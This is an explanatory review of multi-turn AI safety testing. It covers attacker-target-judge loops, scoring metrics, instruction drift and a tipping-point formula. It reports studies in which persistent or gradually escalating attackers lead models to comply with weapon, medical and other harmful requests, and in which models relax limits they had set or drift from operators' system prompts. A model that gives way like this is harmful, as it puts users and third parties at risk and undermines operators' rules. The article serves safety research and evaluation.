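# How conversation length affects attackers and defenders in multi-turn AI safety

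## What a multi-turn safety test consists of

Multi-turn safety testing measures whether a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, keeps refusing harmful requests as a conversation gets longer. Developers train these models to refuse requests such as those for weapon instructions or help with fraud. The usual test sends one harmful message and records one reply. But after a refusal, people rephrase their requests and add reasons, and some talk to the same assistant for weeks. Researchers have therefore begun to test whole conversations, mostly by having a second language model play the persistent user.

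Conversation length can affect both models in such a test. The target model, which is the one being tested, may refuse a harmful request at the first turn but comply at the fortieth (a turn is one user message and the model's reply). The attacker model, which plays the user, may lose track of the harmful objective it was supposed to pursue.

### What the model reads before it replies

A chat model carries nothing over from one reply to the next. OpenAI describes each request to its models as independent and stateless, so the software around the model has to supply the earlier exchange again to continue a conversation. *Using the Messages API*, an Anthropic guide for programmers who build on Claude, gives an example in which a greeting takes up 12 input tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The next request contains the greeting, Claude's answer and a new question, and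 takes up 30. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers, so the programmer doesn't have to send it again. The model still has to process the earlier messages, and OpenAI bills all their tokens as input each time.

The history consists of the earlier messages, the model's earlier replies, and the output of any tools it has used. The model reads all of this before each answer, so at turn 20 it still reads a refusal it gave at turn 1 or a concession it made at turn 12.

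The system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer or operator places before the conversation, such as a bank's rules for its customer-service assistant. The context window is the largest amount of text that a model can read at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it reaches one million tokens on several Claude models, and the system prompt, messages, tool results and reply in progress all count toward it. When a conversation approaches the limit, chat software can discard the oldest text or replace part of the history with a summary, a step that developers call compaction.

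The system prompt stays the same length as the conversation grows, so it makes up a shrinking share of the model's input. A 1,000-token system prompt is two thirds of the input after 500 tokens of conversation and less than 4% after 25,000.

### How training teaches refusal

A model trained only to continue text has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency afterwards by training the model on examples. In one common format, each example contains a request, a preferred reply and a rejected reply, and training makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a safety training method, uses 400 such examples, each limited to a single exchange. The preferred replies include 222 different refusals, with a median length of 14 words. The method is meant to remain effective over several turns, but *TRACE* lists as an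 assumption that training on single exchanges carries over to conversations, and the training data do not support this.

Training a model on a few hundred refusals can teach it to refuse far more than those few hundred requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes this to the similarity between harmful prompts, which means that each training step on one also makes refusal more likely on the others. The effect also spread to ordinary, harmless prompts, where the probability of refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. Refusal may carry over less well to long conversations, because a mildly worded request that follows 29 earlier exchanges looks much less like the training prompts than a blunt request on its own does. This is an inference from the mechanism, not a measurement.

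Most safety training appears to use short examples. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, write that most of it optimises models against single harmful prompts, with feedback on isolated replies. One exception is the public training set of 11,270 dialogues with images from *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026), which was built because existing sets of that type stopped at one turn. Large developers publish little about their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much the leading models are trained on long conversations.

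### The loop of attacker, target and judge

An automated test has three roles. The attacker model has a harmful objective, such as obtaining a phishing email that impersonates a bank. The target model has no information about that objective beyond what the conversation reveals. The judge, which can be a model, a classifier or a person, labels the target's replies safe or unsafe.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, use a notation that fits almost every such test. Call the objective $x$, the attacker's message at turn $t$ the query $q_t$, the target's reply $r_t$, and the history after that turn $H_t$. The starting history $H_0$ is empty or holds only a system prompt. Each turn then runs through four steps:

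1. The attacker writes a message from its objective and the history so far: $q_t = A(x, H_{t-1})$.
2. The target replies to that message, with the same history in view: $r_t = M(q_t, H_{t-1})$.
3. The judge scores the reply against the objective: $s_t = J(r_t, x)$.
4. The history grows by one exchange: $H_t = H_{t-1} + (q_t, r_t)$.

Then the loop starts again with $t+1$. *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn attacks (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), describes how the test usually ends. The tester sets a turn budget $N$, the maximum number of turns, and a threshold $\tau$ for the judge's score. The attack succeeds at the first turn where $s_t \geq \tau$ and fails if no reply reaches the threshold by turn $N$. Because a language model's output is partly random, the same objective can produce a different conversation on every run, so a careful test runs each objective many times.

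Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, ran a small test that follows this scheme closely. The test set one attacker model against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with five objectives per target, for a total of 15 conversations of at most ten turns each. The attacker and target both received the full history. Three judge models scored each reply from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (complete and directly usable content), and the attack counted as a success when at least two judges gave a 4 or a 5. The judges received only the current reply, and the attacker never received the scores. A conversation also ended early if the attacker declined twice in a row to write the next message.

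Other tests change parts of the loop. Salmani and Lewis continue the conversation after the first unsafe reply to see how the target behaves afterward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test that grades each conversation as a whole. Policy specialists write a description of a user, including the user's aims and tactics, and an older Claude model writes that user's messages. The conversation passes only if the target behaves appropriately throughout.

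The judge deserves as much attention as the other two roles. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same attack outputs to different judges, the measured success changed substantially because the judges disagreed on the line between partial progress and success. A judge that sees only one reply can also miss harm that builds up over several, though Salmani and Lewis caution that if it reads the whole conversation, the hostile context may influence its verdict on an ambiguous reply. In practice, developers rely on model judges, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes human review as an additional check on the grades.

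### Turns, tokens and attempts

The "length" of a conversation can mean the number of turns, the number of tokens in the history, or the number of attempts the attacker has had to draw out an unsafe reply. In the loop above, all three rise together because every turn adds text to the history and gives the attacker another try. For this reason, Salmani and Lewis attribute the decline they observed to sustained persistence in general and do not claim that the number of turns alone caused it. With an adaptive attacker, the difficulty of the attacks can also rise with length. In the tests of *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a training method for models that process images as well as text, later turns carry stronger and better hidden attacks.

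A test can vary the number of turns and the number of tokens separately. A single message with a long document attached puts many tokens in one turn. By contrast, if every turn adds 500 tokens, a conversation reaches turn 51 with a history of 25,000 tokens. That is a very long chat, but it fills only a fortieth of a million-token context window.

An attacker that can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again can make more attempts than there are turns in the history. In an internal test of its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic gives an automated attacker 400 calls to the target and lets it rewind in this way. The attacker can use all 400 calls without building a history of 400 turns.

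Zhang and colleagues compared five known attack methods after fixing the turns, retries, calls to the target and strategies that each could use, and some methods lost much of their advantage. A reported success rate therefore partly reflects how much searching the tester allowed. Li and colleagues found that success depended more on how an attacker organises the request over the conversation than on matched increases in the amount of text or the number of queries. A finding that success rises with length therefore doesn't show which of these factors caused the increase.

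### The rate at one turn and the rate over a conversation

Results come in two forms that are easy to confuse. The safe-response rate is the share of the target's replies at a given turn that the judge labels safe. The attack success rate is the share of conversations in which at least one reply counts as a success for the attacker. Suppose a tester runs four conversations of four turns each and lets all of them continue to the end:

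| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | safe | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Conversation B | safe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| Conversation C | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Conversation D | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Safe-response rate | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The target's safe-response rate drops to 75% at turn 2 and stays there. The attack success rate keeps rising, however, from 0% for a test that stops after one turn to 25% after two, 50% after three and 75% after four. It can't fall as turns are added, because a conversation with one unsafe response counts as failed even if later responses are safe.

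If all three unsafe replies had come in conversation A, at turns 2, 3 and 4, the bottom row of the table would be the same, and the attack success rate would be 25%. In general, the attack success rate lies between the largest $u_t$ and the sum of all $u_t$ (or 100%, if the sum is larger), where $u_t$ is the share of unsafe replies at turn $t$. Where it falls in that range depends on whether the same conversations keep failing or new ones do. Judging whether a target weakens over time requires the unsafe share at each turn. In tests that stop at the first success, this share is calculated only over the conversations still running and is called the hazard.

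Several studies report results at a few fixed conversation lengths, rather than after every turn or as a single total. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of role-playing companion models, generates 1,300 separate dialogues at each of four lengths (1, 3, 5 and 7 turns) and gives each dialogue one label. *SafeMT* (2025) reports attack success for single prompts and for dialogues of 2, 4, 6 and 8 turns, and finds that harmful replies generally become more common as the dialogues get longer. Designs like these show that models fail more often in longer conversations, but they cannot by themselves show how much of the increase comes from the model's weakening resistance and how much from the attacker having more chances.

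In Anthropic's child safety tests without a system prompt, the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful prompts, but behaved appropriately throughout in only 84% of conversations (plus or minus 6 points). The greater number of replies in a conversation would not alone produce that gap, since ten independent replies at 99.90% each would leave about 99% of conversations without a harmful reply. However, the two tests use different scenarios and grading, so part of the gap may reflect harder material rather than length. With the system prompt of the consumer product claude.ai, the figures were 99.98% and 100%.

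Single-prompt scores can also change differently from conversation scores between one model and the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model had a slightly lower harmless rate on single prompts than its predecessor, while in conversations it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations.

### Two claims about long conversations

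The first claim is that a long history weakens the target. Salmani and Lewis provide the longest series of measurements for this claim. They tested three openly available models on two harmful objectives, and a safety classifier labelled every reply. Safe-response rates ranged from 85% to 100% at turn 1, from 38% to 61% at turn 6, and from 15% to 44% at turn 51. (The paper counts each message separately, so its depths 11 and 101 correspond to turns 6 and 51.) Three small or mid-sized models and two objectives are too few to show how common this decline is. But Anthropic's reviewers noticed something similar in Mythos 5.1, a much stronger model. In extended conversations, it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

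The second claim is that a long history also weakens the attacker. While building the test described above, Owiredu-Ashley saw the attacker model gradually abandon its assigned objective, and calls this attacker drift. The attacker had been trained on single-turn examples but had to stay on task for up to ten turns, so it was in much the same position as a target that learned refusal from single prompts. The experiment by Salmani and Lewis, in which the same model played both roles, offers weak evidence of drift too. After roughly turns 16 to 21, the classifier labelled about half or more of the attacker's messages safe, even as the target's replies kept getting worse. This evidence is weak because mildly worded messages can still serve a harmful objective.

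The two effects push the measured success rate in opposite directions. If an attack stops succeeding after turn 10, the target may have started refusing consistently, or the attacker may have stopped asking, and we can't tell which from the success rate alone.

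## Why models follow instructions less well as the history grows

Language models follow instructions less reliably over several turns, even when the user is cooperative. Safety testers have to allow for this decline because the target model's rules are instructions too. If a bank's assistant stops following one of its rules by turn 14 of a friendly chat, an attacker who gets past the same rule at turn 14 did not necessarily cause the failure.

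### One task, split over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss by giving models the same task both in one message and split across several. The researchers took 600 instructions from standard tests of programming, database queries, tool calls, arithmetic, table captions and summaries, and cut each into short messages. In one arithmetic problem, the model has to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. The first message of the split version contains only the question, and later ones add his hourly output, the target of 60 and the rate at which the snowballs melt. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out.

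The experiment covered 15 models, with ten runs per instruction and more than 200,000 conversations in all. Average scores were 39% lower when models received the instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received the original. Cutting up the instruction caused little of this drop, since models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept about 95% of their original score. On database queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100 with the original instruction, 94.9 with the list and 43.8 over several turns.

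Most of the drop in performance came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues compared a model's best runs (the 90th percentile) with its worst (the 10th) on each instruction. The best runs scored 16% lower in conversation than with a single message, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but less reliably. The bad runs matter most for a safety rule, because an attacker can try again.

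This loss doesn't build up steadily as the conversation gets longer. In a smaller experiment, the same group split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Both models became unreliable with two pieces and did not get much worse with more. Splitting did no harm when each new piece only required an addition to the previous answer. For example, both models translated a ten-sentence document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time. So the loss depends on having to revise earlier work.

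The newest models in the experiment, such as GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from early 2025. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, write that even frontier models still have the gap, though their own results come from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model to answer a split instruction the way it answers the complete one, which brought conversation scores to between 92% and 100% of single-message scores. No repeat of the full experiment on the leading models of late 2026 appears to have been published, so the size of the gap in those models is unknown. The training result suggests that, at least in short conversations, the loss is something training can change rather than a fixed limit of the architecture.

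### Standing instructions that fade

The split tasks test whether a model can combine new information. With a system prompt, the model receives the whole instruction at the start and only has to keep following it. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One prompt might tell the model to answer in French, and the other to always be joyful. At each turn, the researchers replaced the user's message with a test question, and a short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, for instance by checking whether it was in French.

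In 200 conversations of eight turns each, the tested copy gradually stopped following its system prompt, an effect that Li and colleagues call instruction drift. It also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could know only from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted too, though both models are now several generations old.

Newer models still drift from their instructions. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 to play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day in 14-turn conversations. After every second turn, four judge models rated the latest messages on an 18-item symptom scale from 0 to 54. In the 200 conversations without any reminder, the average rating fell from 27.5 at the first check to 7.6 at the last. In the fitted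 trend, the rating fell by about 8 points between turns 2 and 4, then by about 2.4 points every two turns.

The ratings may overstate how much of the instruction the models lost. A model can run out of symptoms to mention in a chat about one school day, and the judges saw only the latest four messages. But repeating the persona during the conversation slowed the later decline by more than a third, so at least part of the decline came from the instruction losing its effect.

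Drift also depends on the persona. Leins and colleagues left out mild and default personas because earlier work had found almost no drift in them, so drift seems to be largest when an instruction requires behaviour far from the model's default. If that holds for safety rules, models should drift from an operator's special restrictions sooner than from refusals trained into their default behaviour, though neither experiment tested this.

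### Attention spread over more tokens

The most common explanation for drift is that a growing history leaves less attention for the instruction. To produce each new token, a transformer (the type of network behind all these models) takes weighted averages of information from the earlier tokens. To get the weights, it computes a score for each earlier token, raises $e$ to each score and divides each result by their sum. The weights therefore add up to 1, so any weight that new text receives leaves less for the text already there.

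Take an instruction of 500 tokens, each with a score 5 points above that of an ordinary token. Each then weighs $e^5$, or about 148, times as much. Beside $m$ ordinary tokens, the instruction's share of attention is

$$\frac{500\,e^5}{500\,e^5 + m}$$

| Other tokens in the history | Attention on the instruction |
|---|---|
| 500 | 99% |
| 25,000 | 75% |
| 99,500 | 43% |
| 999,500 | 7% |

The second row corresponds to the very long chat described earlier, at turn 51 with 500 tokens per turn. Even there, the instruction keeps three quarters of the attention, and its share falls below half only when the history is several times longer. Based on these numbers, dilution is a minor problem for most chats but a serious one for models that work with hundreds of thousands of tokens.

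This toy model leaves out most of what a real model does. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and some can focus on instructions while others attend to the latest message. The scores also change with the text the model is writing. Because the weights grow exponentially with the scores, the score advantage would only have to rise from 5 to about 10.3 to offset the growth from 500 to 99,500 other tokens, and a model could learn to do this. An instruction can also influence the output indirectly, through earlier replies. If a model has answered in French for 20 turns, those replies favour more French even if the model gives no weight to the original instruction.

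Li and colleagues measured the actual share of attention on the system prompt in one attention head of Llama 2 7B over 12 conversations. The share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Dilution alone would produce a smooth decline with every added token, whether the model or the user wrote it. Their theoretical explanation is that the model's own text stays similar to the system prompt in its internal representation, while the user's messages introduce unrelated material. They note that the measurement shows only that attention and obedience fall together, not that one causes the other.

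A further experiment raised the system prompt's share of the attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, for example, a share of 25% becomes 50%. Llama 2 70B then followed its system prompt better but scored lower on a test of general knowledge. The result shows that extra attention strengthens an instruction, but not that lost attention had weakened it, since the same boost might help whatever the original cause was.

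Another finding counts against simple dilution. Leins and colleagues cite earlier studies, including some of their own, in which models still answered in character when asked directly about their persona, even after their spontaneous behaviour had drifted. The models could evidently still access the instruction. A direct question probably raises the attention scores of the tokens that describe the persona, while ordinary conversation doesn't. If so, the drift would occur because the current message doesn't raise those scores, and the length of the history would matter less.

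### Position in the conversation

Models also use some parts of a history better than others. Laban and colleagues found that models adjusted their answers too much to the first and last turns and neglected the turns between. Models are therefore more likely to overlook a condition that the user mentions at turn 4 of 8 than one mentioned at the start.

Position can explain only part of the loss. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini already became unreliable in two-turn conversations, which have no middle. The models that Li and colleagues tested also drifted away from the system prompt, even though it comes at the start, where a bias toward early text should protect it. Position probably matters more for rules that arise during a conversation, such as a user's request at turn 10 not to bring up a subject again.

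### Early guesses

In the split tasks, models often gave a complete answer before they had enough information, and filled the gaps with assumptions. When later messages contradicted an assumption, the models tended to patch the old answer rather than start again, so their answers became longer and more cluttered.

The scoring strengthens this finding. In the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the conversation continued after a wrong attempt, and any later correct answer received full credit. An early guess could therefore lower the score only by affecting later replies.

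Extra reasoning before each reply didn't help. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models. The reasoning models' replies were on average 33% longer than the others', and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions, which a model can later mistake for the user's requirements.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss in performance to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, and argues that the models' underlying ability is intact. This fits the original experiment, in which nobody told the models that more information was coming. Without that warning, it was reasonable to answer a vague first message with a best guess, and many users would prefer that to a string of questions. The model fails later, when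 the guess turns out to be wrong and it keeps building on it.

A similar failure could affect safety. If a model starts treating the user as a nurse at turn 2, it may continue to do so after later messages make it implausible that the user is one. This is a hypothesis, since the split tasks include no such case.

### The model's own mistakes in the history

A wrong reply stays in the history and can mislead the model in every later answer. To see whether forgotten information alone explained the low scores, Laban and colleagues added a last message to the split conversations that repeated every piece of the instruction. These are the average scores over four tasks:

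| | Original instruction | All pieces in one list | Pieces over several turns | Several turns, then all pieces repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |

The last message contains the same information as the list, and the main difference is the conversation before it. Repeating the pieces closed about half of the gap. The remaining 14 to 18 points come from having the earlier conversation in the history, even though the model no longer needs to remember anything from it.

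That earlier conversation contains wrong answers, wordy replies and much extra text, and the comparison can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would replace the wrong replies with neutral ones of equal length and leave everything else unchanged.

With randomness turned down, GPT-4o's best and worst runs differed by only 2.8 points when it received the complete instruction at once. When the instruction was split across turns, the difference stayed around 30 points, even with randomness also turned down for the simulated user. Replies still vary slightly at this setting, and a single different word in an early reply changes the history for every reply after it.

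Models also pick up more than mistakes from their history. In the experiment with two copies of Llama 2, the tested copy began following the other's instruction without making any factual error, just by continuing the style of the conversation. The same can happen to an attacker model that runs on a system prompt.

Of the four explanations, models' reliance on their earlier replies has the best support in short conversations, where the evidence includes a direct comparison with and without the history. Dilution of attention is more plausible in very long conversations, but attention was measured in only one head of a 2023 model.

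### A formula for the tipping point

Johnson and Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, have tried to calculate when a model's output turns bad. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), they derived an exact formula for a single isolated attention head. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), they extended it to whole models by approximation. The journal *Patterns* published a version of the work on 8 October 2026, according to Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system*.

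The formula treats a conversation as a sequence of ideas, each represented by a vector (a list of numbers taken from inside the model). For a question about the shape of the Earth, $B$ is the average vector of six phrases that express the desirable answer, "round", and $D$ is the average for the undesirable answer, "flat". The dot product of two vectors, written $B \cdot D$, is large when they are long and point in similar directions. The calculation then works as follows:

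1. The attention head forms a weighted average of everything in the conversation so far.
2. It outputs $B$ or $D$, whichever has the larger dot product with that average.
3. The output joins the conversation and changes the average for the next step.

If $B \cdot D$ is greater than $B \cdot B$, every good output moves the balance slightly towards the bad one. The earlier conversation, made up of the items $P_i$, may favour $B$ at first, but its contribution is fixed while the good outputs keep adding up. The output tips after $n^*$ good ones:

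$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i \cdot B - P_i \cdot D)\, e^{P_i \cdot B/T}}{(B \cdot D - B \cdot B)\, e^{B \cdot B/T}}$$

The result is rounded up to a whole number, and a negative result means the output tips immediately. $T$ is a constant that depends on the model's design. The numerator measures how strongly the conversation so far favours the good answer, and the denominator measures how much each further good output erodes that advantage.

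Johnson and Huo illustrate this with the two-dimensional vectors $B = (0.8, 0)$, $D = (0.9, 0.5)$ and a question $A = (0.4, -0.3)$. The conversation so far consists of the question, two other remarks $C$, and the question again. With $T = 1$, the formula gives 0.14 if $C = (0.2, 0.2)$, which leans towards $D$, so the output tips after one good answer. If $C = (-0.2, -0.2)$, it gives 3.3, so the output tips after four.

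The formula makes several strong assumptions. It replaces all the heads and layers of a model with one effective head, ignores each item's position in the text, and reduces whole sentences to a few category vectors. It also requires $B \cdot D$ to exceed $B \cdot B$, which is possible only if $D$ is longer than $B$. The paper acknowledges that safety training can alter the vectors so that this condition no longer holds for a given topic, in which case good output can continue indefinitely.

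In Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026), Johnson says that the order of a conversation matters as much as its content. In one demonstration, the same questions about vaccines, violence and self-harm drew only bad answers in one order and only good ones in another. But the formula above is a plain sum, so rearranging the $P_i$ doesn't change it. Order can affect the result only by changing the model's replies, which also enter the sum.

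The February 2026 tests used six small models with 124 to 410 million parameters, including GPT-2 from 2019. None had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Each model continued four prompts for 300 tokens, so the tests covered single replies rather than multi-turn conversations. Excluding control prompts, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases. A rule that always predicts immediate tipping would have been right in 13, only three fewer. Only five of the 18 cases could test the most interesting claim about the formula, that it can forecast a delayed turn for the worse.

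The predictions also relied partly on the model's own output. Before applying the formula, the procedure lets the model write one token, and if that token already leans towards $D$, it records a prediction of immediate tipping. In those cases the method detects a change that has already begun, which may be useful in a monitor but is barely a forecast.

Later tests are broader. Europa Press reports that 18 of 19 predictions for seven public models were correct, and *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) extends the comparison to models with up to 12 billion parameters. The significance of the 18 correct predictions again depends on how many of the cases involved a delay.

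The evidence is weaker for commercial chatbots, because outsiders can't read the internal vectors the formula needs. The February paper compares its general predictions with a study in which ChatGPT-4o gave harmful content in 53% of 1,200 responses to risky prompts. It finds matching patterns, such as answers becoming more harmful after the first bad one, but reliance on earlier replies would produce that pattern too. Europa Press reports that separate tests of leading commercial chatbots also showed the behaviour the formula suggests. But matching a general pattern is a weaker test than predicting when a particular conversation will turn harmful. The formula's best-supported predictions are therefore those for small models without safety training, and these are mostly short-range.

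## How refusals change under persistent pressure

The studies in the previous section involved cooperative users or no users at all. When a user keeps pursuing a harmful objective, the target has to refuse at every turn, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how reliably it does so. In the longest experiment, the targets eventually complied in most conversations, but in a controlled comparison, asking again after a refusal had almost no effect.

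### Fifty-one turns of pressure

Salmani and Lewis tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B, which anyone can download and run. Every conversation opened with one of two fixed requests, either for specialised medical advice that a model should leave to a clinician, such as medication doses, or for dangerous information about building a weapon. After the target model's first reply, a second copy of the same model took over as the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the objective. It used no encoded text, role-play or other known tricks for getting past refusals. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply.

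In the short version of the experiment, the target wrote two alternative first replies, the attacker wrote two follow-ups to each, the target wrote two replies to each of those, and so on until the target's sixth reply. A complete tree of these messages contains $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ six-turn conversations, and the researchers generated ten trees for each combination of model and request. Each further turn would multiply the number of conversations by four, so the long version used 2,500 unbranched conversations per combination, each running to turn 51.

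These are the safe-response rates:

| Target | Request | Turn 1 | Turn 6 | Turn 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The refusal rate fell in all six combinations of model and request, by an average of 47 points between turns 1 and 6 and another 19 points over the following 45 turns. All three models did worse on the medical request than on the weapon request.

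The first column is based on only 20 replies per combination, because each of the ten trees contains two first replies. Even when all 20 are safe, the true rate could be as low as 83%. The sixth turn has 20,480 replies per combination, but many of them share most of their history, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent replies would. The fall in the rate of safe replies is still far too large to be explained by chance in the small first sample.

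Two other limits matter more. The same model played both attacker and target, so a target with 3 billion parameters faced an attacker of the same size. The results therefore don't show how any target would fare against a stronger attacker, and a difference between two rows of the table could come from either role. Also, only one classifier judged the replies, and Salmani and Lewis left checks by other classifiers or by people for later work. This matters most for the medical request, because a classifier and a doctor could easily disagree about which replies are unsafe.

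The safe-response rate can also fall without the target's resistance weakening. Suppose a target that has stayed safe so far has a 13% chance of failing at each turn after the first, and never returns to refusing once it fails. The safe-response rate then drops from 100% at turn 1 to 50% at turn 6, although a target that has not yet failed is just as hard to break at turn 6 as at turn 2. Because Salmani and Lewis kept conversations going after a first failure, their rates mix new failures with continuing ones. They recommend that future tests also record when the first unsafe reply comes and whether the target recovers.

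The researchers think the conversation history drives the decline. The attacker's messages became milder during the long conversations, but the target did not become safer again, as it should have if it reacted only to the latest message. Earlier demands and partial concessions stay in the history, and each concession may make the next one more likely. The researchers are cautious about this argument because mild messages can still serve the attacker's objective.

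### Repeating a request and building up to it

The survey of multi-turn attacks by Li and colleagues sets out two competing explanations for why conversation history might weaken refusals. The accumulation hypothesis holds that a longer history makes a target less safe, whatever the history contains. The organisation hypothesis holds that success depends on how the attacker arranges the harmful objective over the conversation, even when the amount of text stays the same.

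The survey compared three ways of attacking four targets, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test collection. The attacker either asked once, asked again after each refusal with slightly different wording, or began with harmless related topics and moved gradually towards the request. Repetition and escalation could each last up to ten turns. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and an attack counted as successful if any reply scored at least 4.

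| Target | Asked once | Repeated after refusals | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition added between 2 and 6 points. Each figure is based on 100 requests, so an increase that small could be chance for any single target, but all four targets showed one. Of the requests a target refused when asked once, it complied with only about 4% to 7% after up to ten retries. Escalation added a further 35 to 59 points.

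This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the accumulation hypothesis. If a long history alone wore down refusals, ten rounds of the same request should have weakened them much more. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of organisation either, because repeating a request fills the history with refusals, while escalating gradually fills it with harmless questions and helpful answers. Escalation may have weakened the targets, or the accumulated refusals may have strengthened them and cancelled out an effect of length, or both.

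Another experiment in the survey comes closer to separating these possibilities. It used seven older, openly available models and 50 harmful final questions. Before each final question, the attacker asked the same number of preparatory questions, which were graded in an existing dataset by how openly harmful they were. These questions rose in severity, stayed mild or came in random order.

Averaged over the seven models, the attack succeeded in 89% of cases with rising questions, 77% with mild ones and 60% with random order. The differences varied widely between models. On Llama-3, the attack succeeded in 82% of cases with rising questions, 46% with mild ones and 48% with random order. On Vicuna-7b, it succeeded in 96% of cases with either rising or mild questions and 24% with random order. Li and colleagues write that the rising order did best on all seven models, but on three of them it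 tied with one of the alternatives.

The survey gives too little attention to the result for mild questions. Those conversations never escalated before the final question, yet the reported gains in attack success ranged from 22 to 96 points. A history of mild, related questions can therefore account for much of an attack's success without careful ordering. This suggests that earlier turns can have a cumulative effect, but that the effect depends on their content. A few mild questions weakened most of these targets considerably, whereas up to ten rounds of refusal in the other experiment barely changed the outcome.

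The survey also compared three attackers that were each limited to seven turns but differed in how flexibly they planned the conversation. Depending on the target, the most rigid attacker succeeded in 27% to 77% of cases and the most flexible in 47% to 98%. On Gemini 3.1 Flash, the newest target, the rate was 27% for the most rigid attacker and 47% for the most flexible. The attackers differed in more than one respect, so it is unclear from the experiment which difference mattered. The results do show that the number of turns is a poor measure of the pressure on a target.

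### Why persistence worked in one experiment and not in the other

Salmani and Lewis describe their attacker as repeating the same harmful request, and their targets complied. In the survey, repetition hardly worked. Several differences between the experiments might explain the conflicting results.

Conversation length doesn't explain the disagreement. Salmani and Lewis's target models had already lost much of their safety by turn 6, well within the survey's ten-turn limit. A 51-turn conversation gives the attacker more time, but the disagreement appears long before the extra turns matter.

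The results disagree even more when they are put on the same measure. Salmani and Lewis report safe-response rates, while the survey reports attack success rates, which can't be lower than the share of unsafe responses at any single turn. The attack success rates for Salmani and Lewis would therefore be at least 39% to 62% by turn 6 and at least 56% to 85% by turn 51. Repetition in the survey reached 9% to 45%, mostly on requests that the targets would have granted immediately. Counting replies after a first failure can help explain why the safe-response rate keeps falling within a conversation, but it can't explain why persistence succeeded so much more often in Salmani and Lewis's results than in the survey.

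The choice of models could matter, since the two experiments had no targets in common. Salmani and Lewis used fairly small models, while the survey included large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. But repetition helped attackers little against any of the survey's four targets, and Salmani and Lewis's targets were not especially weak at the start. Llama-3.2-3B gave no unsafe first reply to either of their requests, whereas Llama-3 complied with about a third of the survey's requests when asked once.

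The judges also applied different standards. Llama Guard classifies a reply as unsafe if it contains content that breaks a safety policy. The survey's threshold of 4 out of 5 requires a more seriously harmful reply, so a partial answer could count as a failure under Llama Guard but not in the survey. The gap would shrink under the survey's threshold if many of the replies Llama Guard flagged were partial answers. The survey also used 100 requests, while the other experiment used two, and persistence could work unusually well on either of those two.

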